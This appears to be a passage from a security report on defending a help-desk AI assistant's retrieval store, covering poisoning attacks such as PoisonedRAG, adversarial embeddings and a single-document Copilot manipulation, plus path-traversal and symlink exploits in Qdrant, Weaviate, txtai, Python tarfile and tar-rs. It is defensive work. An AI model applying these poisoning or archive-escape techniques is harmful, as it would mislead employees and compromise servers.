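The study's own defence, VectorPin, uses digital signatures. The holder of a private key can sign data, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the data has not changed since. After converting a chunk into a vector, the ingestion service separately hashes the text and the vector's exact bytes, then signs a record containing both hashes, the name of the embedding model and the time.

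When a program later reads the chunk, it checks the signature, recomputes both hashes and compares them with the signed ones. Even the smallest rotation changes the vector's hash. VectorPin reports an unknown key, a changed vector, changed text and an unexpected model as separate errors, because they call for different responses. A changed vector suggests tampering, while changed text may only mean that someone edited a manual without signing it again.

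A signature still passes the check if someone copies the chunk, its vector and its signed record into another collection, so the record should also include the chunk's identifier and the collection's name. The check also needs the original vector. Some databases save memory with product quantization, which keeps only an approximation of each vector, so every vector they return would fail the check.

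A valid signature proves that someone with the key signed this vector and text together and that neither has changed since, but not that the vector represents the text, because a dishonest signer can sign any pair. A signed dataset from a software vendor could therefore contain Black-Hole vectors that the vendor, or an intruder in its systems, added before signing.

A signature also doesn't prove that the text is true. If the contractor uploads a guide with a false portal address, the company's own ingestion service will embed it correctly and sign it, and every later signature check will pass.

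### Recomputing vectors from text

The simplest defence against supplied vectors is for the ingestion service to discard any vector that arrives with a text and compute a new one with the company's own model. This removes Black-Hole vectors and hidden data, because neither comes from the text. Comparing the supplied vector with the new one is less reliable, since a slightly rotated vector can still have a cosine similarity of 1.000 to the original.

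Li and colleagues consider it too expensive to convert a whole store again often, and for 138 million documents it took more than 10 hours on eight high-end processors. A single import costs much less. At the lower of the two prices they quote, $0.02 per million tokens, and about 270 tokens for a 200-word chunk, a million chunks would cost:

1,000,000 × 270 = 270 million tokens

270 × $0.02 = $5.40

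The contractor's guide passes this check unchanged because its vectors were computed from its text. A more skilled attacker can search for wording that produces a useful vector. *TROPT* (2026) describes adding optimised text to ten malicious passages so that they rank highly for chosen questions. It includes a method for commercial embedding models that attackers can access only through an API.

Such text can read strangely, so some defences measure perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text poorly. But *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (Li and Lupart, 2025) generates adversarial text with low perplexity, and ordinary false statements read normally. Chen and colleagues would have had to discard about 512,000 genuine documents to remove half of their 40 planted ones by perplexity. The remaining 20 would still have reached the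 results for 61% of questions.

### Counting how often each chunk appears

The help desk can run a sample of real questions through the search each week and count how often each chunk appears in the results. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool for this that works with Qdrant and several other databases. The tool gives more weight to high ranks and measures how far each chunk's count is from the median. It also checks whether a chunk appears in results for many unrelated subjects, which few legitimate chunks do.

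In tests with ten planted items among about 5,000, the tool ranked nine of them in the ten most suspicious items and all ten in the top 20. The researchers also ran it on a million clean web passages to measure false alarms. None of the 1,000 most suspicious passages scored above 10, while planted items in the smaller tests scored 13 to 17. These scores come from different collections, so here too a company should set the threshold on its own data.

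Counting works less well when the attacker targets one subject. The figures below are invented, for 1,000 logged questions of which 40 are about passwords:

| Chunk | Appearances in all 1,000 | Appearances in the 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Vector planted near the centre | 300 | 12 |
| False portal address | 20 | 20 |
| Genuine reset instructions | 25 | 25 |

The planted vector stands out at once, but the false address appears in only 2% of all results, so the company has to count results separately for each subject to notice it. Habler and colleagues found the same in a test where 15 harmless but popular items took all the top places on the list of suspects. None of the ten planted items that targeted one subject appeared on the list until the researchers restricted the questions to that subject, and then all ten did.

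Even then, a high count doesn't show that a chunk is malicious, because the genuine instructions appear more often than the false address. Automatically removing frequent chunks would delete some of the most useful pages in the store. The count is better used to decide what a person reads first, starting with frequent chunks from outsiders.

An attacker can also spread an attack over many documents. Chen and colleagues tested two frequency checks on their attack, which used 40 planted documents, and neither check detected any of them. If each question had retrieved only one of the 40, each document would have appeared for fewer than 2% of questions on the topic on average. They did not test counting appearances within a single topic. Adding up appearances by sender would expose the 40 documents if they all came from one account, but not if each came from a different account.

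### Near-duplicates and limits per source

PoisonedRAG plants several texts that make the same claim. Zou and colleagues tried removing texts with identical hashes, but the attack's success rates did not change because GPT-4 had worded each passage differently. The help desk should instead look for chunks whose vectors are very close or that share long runs of words. This check could catch the simplest form of PoisonedRAG, in which all five texts start with the same question, but an attacker can avoid it by rewording the question each time.

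Document stores with no malicious content also contain many near-duplicates, such as two editions of a manual or the same safety notice in every guide. The help desk can keep them all but let only one from each group into the model's prompt, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating a claim in slightly different words.

Limiting the number of chunks from each source has a similar effect and doesn't depend on the wording. The search fetches, say, 20 chunks, and the assistant takes the best five with at most one from any outside account, so an attacker can't fill the prompt from one account. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, with 500,000 documents, planted texts took all five places for 35% of questions. The limit has to use the account in the upload log, not the author named in the document.

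The limit on passages per document can also remove useful ones. An employee's question about the VPN may need three passages from the contractor's guide, and a limit of one would remove two of them. The help desk could allow three passages from a guide that IT staff have read and approved, and one from any other document.

One false chunk can still be enough to mislead a system when nothing contradicts it. Habler and colleagues cite a demonstration in which the security company Zenity Labs misled Microsoft 365 Copilot with a single document. Changing the question or the ranking does little to stop these attacks. Rewording each question reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions only from 97% to 87%, and a second ranking model reduced the success rate of Chen and colleagues' attack in a collection of two million documents from 29% to 27%.

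The help desk therefore needs a correct page to counter the false one. IT staff can publish the portal's address in the policy collection, which the contractor cannot write to, and the assistant can always include the best match from that collection when someone asks about passwords. The assistant can also take the address only from that page, never from a vendor's guide. The company has to do this subject by subject, so it should start with those where a wrong answer would do the most harm, such as passwords, payments and security settings.

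## How a snapshot can write outside the restore directory

The ingestion service keeps the contractor out of the policy collection, but a restore bypasses that service and creates files directly in the database's storage. If the restore code lets a snapshot determine where those files go, whoever made the snapshot may be able to replace the policy collection or the database program itself.

### From archive entries to files

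Each entry in a tar archive has a header, followed by the content if the entry is a file. The header gives the entry's name, type, size and permissions. An entry can be a regular file, a directory, a symbolic link or a hard link, which is a second name for an existing file. For a link, the header also gives the target. Whoever makes the archive chooses all of these values, including ones that no ordinary backup program would produce.

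A simple restore routine goes through the entries in order:

1. Read the header.
2. Join the path of the restore directory to the entry's name.
3. Create a file, directory or link at the resulting path.
4. If the entry is a file, copy its content there.

The database then loads the files as a collection. Qdrant, for example, extracts the data for each shard (a part of a collection that the database stores separately) and registers the shards with the cluster. The simple routine above writes the archive's files before loading them, so a malicious archive doesn't have to contain a working collection. An administrator who sees an error therefore can't assume the restore changed nothing.

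### Resolving four names from /srv/db/restore

Suppose the database restores snapshots into /srv/db/restore and starts from a script at /srv/app/start.sh. An ordinary snapshot entry might be named "segments/0/data.bin". The restore routine joins the directory and the entry name, and writes to /srv/db/restore/segments/0/data.bin, as intended.

A second entry has the name "../../app/start.sh". The joined path is /srv/db/restore/../../app/start.sh, which the operating system follows from left to right:

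/srv/db/restore, then ".." → /srv/db

/srv/db, then ".." → /srv

/srv, then "app/start.sh" → /srv/app/start.sh

The entry replaces the start-up script. An attacker who doesn't know how deep the restore directory is can add extra ".." segments, because they have no effect once the path reaches the root directory.

A third entry has the absolute path "/srv/app/start.sh" as its name. The usual join functions in Python and Rust discard the restore directory when the entry's name is an absolute path, so the file goes to /srv/app/start.sh. Go's join function keeps both parts, which gives the harmless path /srv/db/restore/srv/app/start.sh.

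The last case needs two entries: a symbolic link named "cache" that points to /srv/app, and a regular file named "cache/start.sh". The routine creates the link, then opens /srv/db/restore/cache/start.sh to write the file. The operating system follows the link at "cache", so the content again ends up in /srv/app/start.sh.

| Entry | Where the content goes | Result of a name check |
|---|---|---|
| File "segments/0/data.bin" | /srv/db/restore/segments/0/data.bin | Accepted |
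| File "../../app/start.sh" | /srv/app/start.sh | Rejected |
| File "/srv/app/start.sh" | /srv/app/start.sh in Python or Rust | Rejected |
| Link "cache" to /srv/app, then file "cache/start.sh" | /srv/app/start.sh | Both accepted |

### Why a name check misses the link

A name check works on the text of the path. It rejects absolute names, removes each ".." along with the directory before it, and accepts the result only if it lies under /srv/db/restore. That last comparison is essential. Semgrep's code-scanning rule *go.lang.security.filepath-clean-misuse.filepath-clean-misuse* warns that Go's Clean function only finds the shortest equivalent path and is not meant to prevent path traversal. For the second entry, Clean would return /srv/app/start.sh, which is just as dangerous. The comparison must also include the final slash in /srv/db/restore/, because /srv/db/restore-old starts with the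 same characters as the permitted directory.

A correct name check stops the second and third entries. It accepts "cache/start.sh" because nothing in that name points outside the restore directory. But the destination depends on what is on the disk when the program opens the path, and the previous entry has just created a link that redirects it. Checking every name before unpacking doesn't help, since the link doesn't exist yet.

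Shortening a path by removing ".." and the folder name before it can also give the wrong answer when that folder is a symbolic link. Suppose "cache" is a link to /srv/app. As text, "cache/../notes.txt" shortens to "notes.txt", which is inside the restore directory. The operating system follows the link to /srv/app before it goes up a level, and reaches /srv/notes.txt. A program that checks the shortened path but opens the original one would write outside the directory.

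To stop the fourth case, the routine has to check each entry's type as well as its name. Hard links need the same check. RustSec, which publishes security notices for Rust libraries, described an archive that creates a link and then lists a regular file under the same name, which makes the library overwrite the link's target.

### Encoded slashes in a request

A path can also come from the request that starts the restore. For example, Qdrant's upload request uses the URL /collections/{name}/snapshots/upload, where the client supplies the collection name. A slash in the name would normally split it into two parts of the URL, but the client can avoid this by encoding the slash as %2F.

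A server commonly splits the address at the slashes and then decodes each part. It would treat "..%2Fother" as a single name when splitting, then decode it to "../other". If the program then joins that name to a directory, the resulting path is outside that directory. A check for slashes that runs before decoding would miss the one encoded as "%2F".

The program therefore has to check the exact text that it will pass to the file system. Some systems decode twice, for example in a proxy and again in the application. The text "%252F" becomes "%2F" the first time and "/" the second, so a check between the two steps would miss the slash. A simpler rule, applied after the last decoding step, is to allow only letters, digits, hyphens and underscores in collection names.

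### Qdrant's snapshot flaws in 2024

Four CVE records published between 29 March and 3 June 2024 describe path flaws in Qdrant's snapshot code. Qdrant has fixed all four flaws, but they are still useful to a reviewer because each involved a different input, and fixing one did not fix the others.

In CVE-2024-2221, an attacker could use the file name sent with an uploaded snapshot to create or overwrite files elsewhere on the server. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2024-2221 Detail* (2024) lists remote code execution as a possible result. Qdrant's *Releases* describes the fix as a "security patch for snapshot upload file name".

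GCVE's *CVE-2024-2221* (2024) lists three version ranges for this flaw. The organisation that issued the CVE lists versions before 1.8.0 as affected, CISA also includes 1.8.0, and NVD lists only 1.7.4. A scanner that relies on NVD's entry could miss a vulnerable 1.7.3 server.

In CVE-2024-3078, Qdrant took the name of an existing snapshot from a request and joined it to the path of its snapshots directory without checking the result. Clients use these names to download and delete snapshots, so the flaw probably let an attacker read or delete other files. Version 1.8.3 fixed it by requiring the file to be inside the snapshots directory, and the US Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) keeps an adapted copy of the patch. GCVE's *CVE-2024-3078* (2024) gives few details and credits the discovery to a tool that analyses code changes on GitHub.

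An attacker could exploit CVE-2024-3584, a flaw in Qdrant, by putting an encoded collection name in the address of the upload request. According to CVEfeed's *CVE-2024-3584* (2024), the attacker could then write a file to an arbitrary location such as /root/poc.txt, though that example would work only if Qdrant ran as root. Version 1.9.0 fixed the flaw.

These three flaws required the attacker to send a request to the database. The exploit for CVE-2024-3829 was instead contained in the snapshot archive, so a dishonest software vendor could have sent the company a malicious snapshot and waited for an administrator to restore it.

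The Qdrant restore code affected by CVE-2024-3829 accepted symbolic links. According to SentinelOne's *CVE-2024-3829*, the restore creates the link first, then writes the attacker's file to the location the link points to. Protect AI's *Arbitrary File Read and Write via Snapshot Recovery* (2024) adds that Qdrant gave predictable names to the directories it used when unpacking tar files. An attacker could give a link one of those names, and Qdrant would unpack the files through the link.

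The flaw also let attackers read files. An attacker could put a link to a configuration file, for example, in the snapshot, and the restored collection would contain that link. When someone made a new snapshot of the collection, Qdrant followed the link and included the file's contents in the new snapshot. The attacker could then download that snapshot and read the file. This attack requires permission to make and download snapshots, which a vendor would not normally have.

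The description in GCVE's *CVE-2024-3829* (2024) lists the development version 1.9.0-dev as vulnerable, but the entry's list of affected products covers every version before 1.9.0. An operator who read only the description could wrongly conclude that a 1.8 server was safe. The security company Miggo lists the affected package as qdrant-client, the Python library that programs use to connect to the database, but the flaw was in the server, so upgrading the library would not have fixed it.

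Version 1.9.0 added a function that rejects any archive entry that is not a regular file or a directory, as Miggo's analysis of the code explains. The function also rejects hard links and device files. NewReleases' *Change log* lists this fix and the one for collection names in the same release.

Qdrant's documentation now covers features added in version 1.20, which is 11 minor versions after 1.9. Current versions still restore tar archives but should reject any that contain a link. A company can test this on a spare server by restoring an archive that contains a link to an empty directory, followed by a text file whose path goes through that link. The restore should fail and leave the directory empty.

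Restoring an old snapshot can require a server that still has these flaws. Qdrant restores a snapshot only to the minor version that created it or the next one. A company with a snapshot from version 1.7 therefore needs a 1.7 or 1.8 server to restore it, and neither version rejects links. That server should be isolated. Even a current database depends on its archive library, where flaws still appear. Snyk's *Symlink Following Affecting qdrant package* (2026) lists one from March 2026 for a packaged build of Qdrant.

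### Weaviate's backup flaw

Weaviate, another open-source vector database, had a similar flaw (CVE-2025-67818) in its backup code. According to *Weaviate security release* (Andreou, 2025), an attacker could use symbolic links, absolute paths or ".." segments to create or overwrite files outside the restore directory, wherever Weaviate itself had permission to write. The attacker needed only "access to create objects", which is the ordinary permission to add data, since Weaviate calls its records objects.

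The fix suggests how adding data could affect a later restore. According to Miggo's *CVE-2025-67818*, the old code joined the restore directory to each entry's name without checking the name, and the new code keeps the result inside the directory. A database normally restores backups it made itself, so a developer might reasonably trust the names in them. But a backup records the names of files in the database's storage. If a value that a user supplied can influence one of those names, the backup preserves it:

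1. A user adds a record containing a value that affects a file name.
2. A scheduled backup copies the name into the archive.
3. Weeks later, an administrator restores the backup.
4. The restore code follows the name and writes the file with the database's permissions.

This sequence is a reconstruction. Neither Andreou nor Miggo identifies which part of an object reaches an entry name. Miggo describes a simpler route, in which the attacker can create or restore a backup. An attacker who can alter backups in a storage bucket wouldn't need to add any records.

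The details matter to the help desk because many more accounts can add records than can restore backups. Until the company upgrades, it should assume that any account that can write to Weaviate directly might be able to influence a restore. After upgrading, it can restore its older backups with the new code, which checks their names. Restoring with an older version would bring the flaw back.

GitLab's *CVE-2025-67818* (2025) lists the fixed versions as 1.30.20, 1.31.19, 1.32.16 and 1.33.4. NVD's range, which GCVE's *CVE-2025-67818* (2025) includes, covers everything before 1.33.4, so a scanner that uses it will wrongly flag the first three fixed versions as vulnerable. Operators who can't upgrade can disable the backup modules by removing them from the "enabled_modules" setting, but would then need another way to back up the database.

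The same releases fixed CVE-2025-67819, which let an attacker read files but not write them. The flaw was in Weaviate's interface for moving shards between servers and did not involve an archive. The interface's GetFile method returns the file that the caller names. Weaviate didn't check that the file was in the shard's directory, so a caller could request any file that the database process could read.

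According to NVD's *CVE-2025-67819 Detail* (2025), an attacker could use this flaw only if the file replication service was reachable and the shard was in a state that pauses file activity. Andreou adds that the interface is off by default and that the flaw first appeared in version 1.30. When those conditions held, the attacker got the file immediately, whereas the backup flaw took effect only when someone ran a restore. An attacker who reads a file containing an administrator's key may then be able to write files too.

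### txtai checked the names but not the links

txtai is an open-source Python framework for semantic search that can load an index of embeddings from a compressed tar file. Its developers had anticipated path traversal and written a function called "validate" to reject unsafe file names. JFrog's *JFSA-2025-001471363* (2025) reports that this function ignored symbolic links, so an archive like the fourth example could write a file anywhere the process had permission. The flaw, CVE-2025-10854, affected versions up to 9.0.0.

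JFrog published its txtai advisory in September 2025, 15 months after the CVE record for Qdrant's symlink flaw. A code reviewer could easily have missed the problem in txtai because the code contained a path check with a reassuring name. The harmless test archive described above would have exposed the flaw.

As with precomputed embeddings, an attacker can publish a malicious index and wait for a developer to load it. JFrog offers no workaround, and Snyk's *UNIX Symbolic Link (Symlink) Following Affecting txtai package* (2025) recommends upgrading to 9.0.1. Developers who can't upgrade should load only indexes they built themselves.

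### From a written file to running code

To run code, an attacker who can write a file needs another program to treat that file as code or as instructions about what to run, as with the start-up scripts and SSH keys in the unstructured flaw. Some of these files take effect within minutes, while others take effect only after a restart or login. An attacker may be able to cause a restart by crashing the database, because many servers restart a failed program automatically.

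The operating system must also permit the write. On Linux, a process needs write permission on a file to change its contents, and write permission on a directory to create or delete files in it. Some unpacking routines replace an existing file by deleting it and creating a new one, so making a script read-only doesn't protect it from them if the database can write to the script's directory.

For the script at /srv/app/start.sh, the result depends on which account runs the database and what that account can change:

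| Setup | Can the restore replace the script? | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| The database runs as root | Yes | Control of the whole machine |
| The database runs as an ordinary account that owns the script | Yes | That account's access at the next start, or root's if the system runs the script as root |
| The database runs as an ordinary account that can write only to its data | No | Changes to stored data, and code execution only if some program runs files from there |
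| The database runs in a container with a read-only file system and a writable data volume | No | The same as above, limited to the container |

These rows assume that the restore code has a flaw and the machine has no other weakness. If the container shares a directory with the host and a program on the host runs files from it, the attacker could escape the container.

Permissions can't protect the database's own data in this way, because the database has to write there. Suppose the policy collection is in /srv/db/collections/policies. A malicious snapshot of the vendor's articles could include a link to that directory and overwrite the company's policies. The assistant would then give employees the attacker's portal address, even though every process and file permission was set correctly. A company can prevent this by running a separate database, under a separate account, for outside collections.

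Running Qdrant 1.8 under an ordinary account reduces the damage from a malicious write, but an attacker could still use a link to steal the database's configuration. Linux file permissions let ordinary accounts read many system files that they can't change, and the database must be able to read its own keys.

### The seven flaws and their scores

| Flaw | Input the attacker controls | Access needed | Effect | Missing check | Fixed in |
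|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qdrant, CVE-2024-2221 | Uploaded file's name | Upload request | Write | File name stays in its directory | 1.8.0 |
| Qdrant, CVE-2024-3078 | Snapshot's name | Snapshot requests | Probably read or delete | Path stays in the snapshots directory | 1.8.3 |
| Qdrant, CVE-2024-3584 | Encoded collection name | Upload request | Write | Name checked after decoding | 1.9.0 |
| Qdrant, CVE-2024-3829 | Links in the archive | Restore request, or an administrator who restores the file | Read and write | Entry type | 1.9.0 |
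| Weaviate, CVE-2025-67818 | Names and links in a backup | Creating objects, then a restore | Write | Path stays in the restore directory | 1.30.20, 1.31.19, 1.32.16, 1.33.4 |
| Weaviate, CVE-2025-67819 | File name in a GetFile call | GetFile calls, with the shard paused | Read | Path stays in the shard's directory | Same versions |
| txtai, CVE-2025-10854 | Links in an index file | Someone who loads the file | Write | Entry type | 9.0.1 |

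Published severity scores for several of these flaws differ widely. For flaws like these, version 3 of CVSS adds a number for how easy the flaw is to exploit to a number for its impact, and rounds the exact sum up to one decimal place. The scorers used the same formula but made different assumptions:

| Flaw | Scorer | Ease | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-3829 | huntr | 3.9 | 5.9 | 9.8 |
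| CVE-2024-3829 | NVD | 3.9 | 5.2 | 9.1 |
| CVE-2024-3584 | huntr | 3.9 | 5.9 | 9.8 |
| CVE-2024-3584 | NVD | 3.9 | 3.6 | 7.5 |
| CVE-2024-3078 | VulDB | 2.1 | 3.4 | 5.5 |
| CVE-2024-3078 | NVD | 3.9 | 5.9 | 9.8 |

huntr, a bug-bounty platform for AI software, assumed that an attacker who can write files can take over the server, read its data and shut it down. For CVE-2024-3584, NVD counted only the change to the files. Databases that copy these scores inherit the disagreement, so OSV's *GHSA-xcr2-h8hv-6227* (2024) lists that flaw at 9.8 and INCIBE's *CVE-2024-3584* (2024) at 7.5. huntr's score is the better guide for a server that runs as root, where one overwritten file can be enough for a takeover.

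The scorers also disagreed about the access an attacker would need to exploit CVE-2024-3078. VulDB, the vulnerability database that issued the CVE, assumed that the attacker had an account and was on a nearby network, while NVD assumed that anyone on the internet could exploit the flaw. Either could be right, depending on the server's configuration.

The 7.2 for Weaviate's backup flaw assumes that the attacker already has high privileges, which fits badly with a description that requires only permission to add data. Changing that assumption to low privileges raises the ease number from about 1.23 to 2.84, while the impact stays at about 5.87:

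High privileges: 1.23 + 5.87 = 7.10, or 7.2 after rounding up the exact sum

Low privileges: 2.84 + 5.87 = 8.71, or 8.8 after rounding up

Published scores for Weaviate's file-read flaw show a similar gap. Andreou gives it 4.9, while OSV's *GHSA-hmmh-292h-3364* (2025) gives it 8.7 under CVSS version 4, assuming the attacker needs no privileges. Andreou's score uses a different CVSS version with a different calculation, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable. A company that never switched on shard movement isn't exposed to this flaw. For the other flaws, a reviewer should check who can send snapshot requests to the server and which account runs the database before relying on a published score.

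## Extracting archives safely

Qdrant, Weaviate and txtai all had code that could extract an archive's files outside the intended directory. A developer who writes or repairs such code can check the entries' names before extracting them, use a library's safe mode, or have the operating system reject any path that leaves the directory.

| Approach | When the check happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
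| Inspect names, then extract | Before the first write | Early entries can change where later names lead |
| Library's safe mode | Just before each entry | The library and the operating system may resolve a path differently |
| Refusal by the operating system | While it opens the file | Protects only the operations that use it |

### The gap between checking a path and using it

If a program checks a path and then opens it, the files on disk can change in between, so the program may approve one file and write to another. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. Neil (2025), in *Traversal-resistant file APIs*, gives the example of a program that expands every link in a path, confirms that the result is inside the permitted directory, and opens it. An attacker who replaces part of the path with a link just after the check can redirect the program outside that directory.

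That attacker needs access to the machine and good timing, but someone who supplies a malicious archive needs neither, because extracting its entries changes the disk in an order they chose, as with the link "cache" in the previous section. Checking each entry immediately before writing it would catch that link, though another process could still change the directory between the check and the write.

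Inspecting an archive before restoring it is least reliable when an administrator lists its contents with one tool and restores them with another. The tools may read the archive differently, and someone may replace the file between the two steps. Comparing hashes before the restore detects a replaced file but not a difference in how the tools read it.

Neil considers name checks sufficient if attackers can't change the local file system, but an archive that can create links lets them change it. An extractor can therefore rely on name checks only if it refuses every link and extracts into an empty directory that no other program changes.

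### What Python's data filter does

Python's standard tarfile module reads and writes tar archives. In the talk *Unarchiving vulnerabilities and avoiding tarpits*, Brown, a Google engineer, traces the module's path traversal problems back to a 2007 CVE. Python's *PEP 706* (2023) introduced extraction filters, which can reject or alter each entry before tarfile writes it.

The strictest built-in filter is called "data". According to the Python documentation's *tarfile* page, it applies these rules:

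- It removes leading slashes from names, then refuses any file whose path would end outside the destination after following links.
- It refuses links with absolute targets or targets outside the destination.
- It refuses device files and pipes.
- It ignores the archive's owner and group, and clears risky permissions such as the one that makes a program run with its owner's rights.

The filter would refuse two of the previous section's dangerous entries, "../../app/start.sh" and the link to /srv/app. It would turn the absolute name into srv/app/start.sh inside the restore directory, which is harmless.

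Python 3.14 made "data" the default extraction filter for tar archives. In earlier versions, a program that doesn't choose a filter gets the equivalent of "fully_trusted", which applies no restrictions. Some older releases received the filters as security updates, so the documentation recommends testing whether the feature exists instead of checking the version number. A program that handles archives from outside sources should stop if the feature is missing. One of the documentation's examples falls back to the old behaviour, which would be unsafe for these archives.

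The documentation says that even with this filter, tarfile "is not suited for extracting untrusted files without prior inspection". The filter doesn't limit the size or number of files or protect against another process changing the directory during extraction. If the filter stops an extraction, files already written may stay on disk.

The filter also accepts links that stay inside the destination. To identify them, it has to predict how the operating system will resolve each link. Researchers have repeatedly found archives that make this prediction wrong.

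### Three bypasses of the filter

CVE-2025-4517, published in June 2025, let an archive write files anywhere the extracting process could write. OSV's *CVE-2025-4517* (2025) gives it a severity score of 9.4. Brown, who found it, traced the cause to realpath, the function the filter used to resolve links. Realpath works through a path from left to right, querying the operating system to check whether each part is a link.

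The operating system limits the length of a path in a single request, to 4,096 bytes on Linux. When a path exceeded the limit, the request failed, but realpath ignored the error and added the rest of the path without resolving it. An archive could therefore place a link so deep that realpath never examined it, and the filter treated the link as an ordinary name inside the destination. The operating system reached the link by a shorter path through other links and followed it outside the destination.

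An error during a security check should be treated as a refusal. Python's fix added a mode to realpath that raises every error except the one for a missing file, since the file being extracted usually doesn't exist yet. Brown had read the filter's code many times and thought it was secure, because the fault was in a function the filter called.

Python's *Multiple CVEs (1 CRITICAL, 3 HIGH, 1 MODERATE) affecting the tarfile module* announced this flaw and four others. One of those, CVE-2025-4435, caused tarfile to extract refused entries even when programs had set it to skip them. The announcement also included a short workaround that checked link targets for "..", but its author replaced the code 25 minutes later. The original code checked hard links but not symbolic ones. It also split each target only at the last slash, so it would have missed "../../x". Developers who write their own name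 checks could easily make the same mistakes.

Turning the filter off doesn't help, because unfiltered extraction already allows writes outside the destination. Google published demonstration code for CVE-2025-4517 (Openwall, 2025), so attackers had a working example to study. Shortly before Python 3.14 was released, Brown reported that about 42% of downloads from Python's public package index went to clients running vulnerable versions.

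The next bypass, CVE-2026-7774, became public on 4 June 2026 and used crafted link entries. According to CPython's patch, *gh-149486*, the filter checked a link's original target but wrote a shortened version of it. Suppose "a" is a link to the directory x/y inside the destination, and a second link has the target "a/../..". The operating system would follow "a" to x/y and then go up two levels to the destination, so the filter approved the target. But tarfile shortened "a/../.." to ".." as text and wrote a link to the destination's parent.

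The filter also treated links whose names ended in a slash as one level deeper than they were, so a target that seemed to stay inside the destination directory could lead outside it. A link could even replace the destination directory and redirect every later entry. A program has to check the exact value it will write, in the location where it will write it.

CVE-2026-11940 followed 19 days later. Tarfile has a fallback for hard links that creates another copy of the entry the hard link refers to. Suppose that entry is a symbolic link at "x/link" with the target "..", which leads from x to the destination. The filter checked the target relative to x, but the fallback created the copy at the top level of the destination, where ".." leads outside it. OSV's *CVE-2026-11940* (2026) describes this as an incomplete fix of CVE-2025-4330, one of the flaws announced the year before. The repair in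 Ulbrych's *gh-151558* (2026) added three lines to tarfile and a new test. Anyone fixing a path flaw should test every way the code can create a file, including fallbacks.

| Python series | CVE-2025-4517 fixed in | CVE-2026-7774 fixed in | CVE-2026-11940 fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9 | 3.9.23 | No release listed | No release listed |
| 3.10 | 3.10.18 | No release listed | 3.10.21 |
| 3.11 | 3.11.13 | No release listed | 3.11.16 |
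| 3.12 | 3.12.11 | No release listed | 3.12.14 |
| 3.13 | 3.13.4 | 3.13.14 | 3.13.15 |
| 3.14 | 3.14.0b3 | 3.14.6 | 3.14.7 |
| 3.15 | Not listed as affected | 3.15.0b2 | 3.15.0b4 |

The third column has gaps because MITRE's *CVE-2026-7774* (2026) lists all releases before 3.13.14 as affected but names no fixed version in the older series. Python's developers did write a fix for 3.10, as CPython's 3.10 version of *gh-149486* shows, so operators of older versions should check whether their build includes the patch.

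MITRE's record gives CVE-2026-7774 a score of 6.9, partly on the assumption that a person must take some action for the attack to work. That score is too low for a pipeline that unpacks archives automatically. CISA knew of no exploitation on the day the flaw became public.

All three bypasses need links in the archive. Tarfile supports links because it is a general-purpose library, but a database restore can usually work without them. Qdrant has rejected them since version 1.9.0. A Python program can do the same with a custom filter that passes regular files and directories to the data filter and raises an error for anything else. Both the documentation and Brown recommend switching off features that a program doesn't need.

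### The same mistake in Rust

Rust prevents many memory errors, such as writing past the end of a buffer, but it doesn't stop a program from following a valid path to the wrong directory. CVE-2026-33056 is an example of this flaw in tar-rs, a Rust library for tar archives. A malicious archive exploits it with a symbolic link to a directory outside the extraction directory, followed by a directory entry with the same name as the link.

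According to Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-33056*, when the library tried to create the directory and found the name taken, it checked whether the existing item was a directory, using a function that follows links. The function followed the link to the outside directory, so the check passed and the library applied the archive's permissions to that directory. An attacker could use this to open a private directory to other accounts or to lock the database out of its own data. The attack works only if the extracting process is allowed to change the outside directory's permissions, which on Linux normally means that it owns the directory or runs as root.

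NVD's *CVE-2026-33056* lists versions up to 0.4.44 as affected and gives the flaw a score of 5.1. Version 0.4.45 fixed it by checking the link itself instead of its target. A reviewer can find the version in use in the project's Cargo.lock file, which records the exact release of each Rust dependency.

The database flaws in the previous section also occurred in memory-safe languages. Qdrant is written in Rust, Weaviate in Go and txtai in Python.

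### Refusal by the operating system

Linux has a system call, openat2, that checks a path while opening it. The program supplies a handle to an open directory, a path relative to it, and flags that restrict how the kernel resolves the path. The manual page, *openat2(2)*, describes several useful flags:

| Flag | What the kernel refuses |
|---|---|
| RESOLVE_BENEATH | Any path that leaves the directory, whether through "..", an absolute name or a link |
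| RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS | Any symbolic link in the path, even one that stays inside |
| RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS | Special links in /proc, which can lead out of a container |
| RESOLVE_NO_XDEV | Any path that crosses into another mounted file system |

With RESOLVE_BENEATH, opening "cache/start.sh" fails if "cache" leads outside the restore directory. The older O_NOFOLLOW flag would not prevent this because it applies only to the last part of a path, here "start.sh". If another process moves directories during the call and the kernel can't rule out an escape, openat2 returns an error. The extractor may then retry, but should do so only a few times.

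Openat2 requires Linux 5.6 or later, and glibc, the usual C library on Linux, has no wrapper function for it. If the call isn't available, the extractor should stop, because falling back to an ordinary open would remove the protection. Openat2 only opens or creates files, so the extractor needs other calls to create directories or change permissions, and has to make those relative to a checked handle too. Openat2 also can't detect an existing hard link to a file outside the extraction directory, because the link looks like any other file.

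Go 1.24 introduced a similar feature, os.Root, which works on several operating systems. A program opens a directory as a root and then creates, reads or deletes files through it. The feature follows links that stay inside the directory but refuses all absolute links and any that lead outside. Neil recommends it for archive extractors.

Go's os.Root does not block mounted file systems, the special files in /proc or device files, according to its source code documentation (Go, 2024). Neil says it allows mounts because ordinary users can't create them. In programs compiled for JavaScript environments, os.Root still has a gap between checking a path and using it. Its Symlink method doesn't check the new link's target, so an extractor that recreates links could leave one pointing outside the root directory. Later calls through os.Root would refuse to follow that link, but a backup program using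 ordinary file functions might follow it.

Go's os.Root has also had flaws. One, described on the oss-sec mailing list in March 2026, let attackers learn whether files outside the root directory existed or how large they were, but not read them. A flaw in Chmod, the method that changes permissions, followed in April. OSV's *GO-2026-4864* (2026) explains that if another process replaced a file with a link at the right moment, Chmod could change the permissions of the link's target, because Linux silently ignored the flag meant to prevent this.

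The third flaw, in July, was that opening "symlink/", with a slash at the end, followed the link even if it led outside the root directory, regardless of timing (Go's *Vulnerability Report*, 2026). Red Hat's *CVE-2026-39822* explains that O_NOFOLLOW doesn't stop the operating system from following a link when the path ends in a slash. Programs that use os.Root need Go 1.25.12, 1.26.5 or a later release to have this fix.

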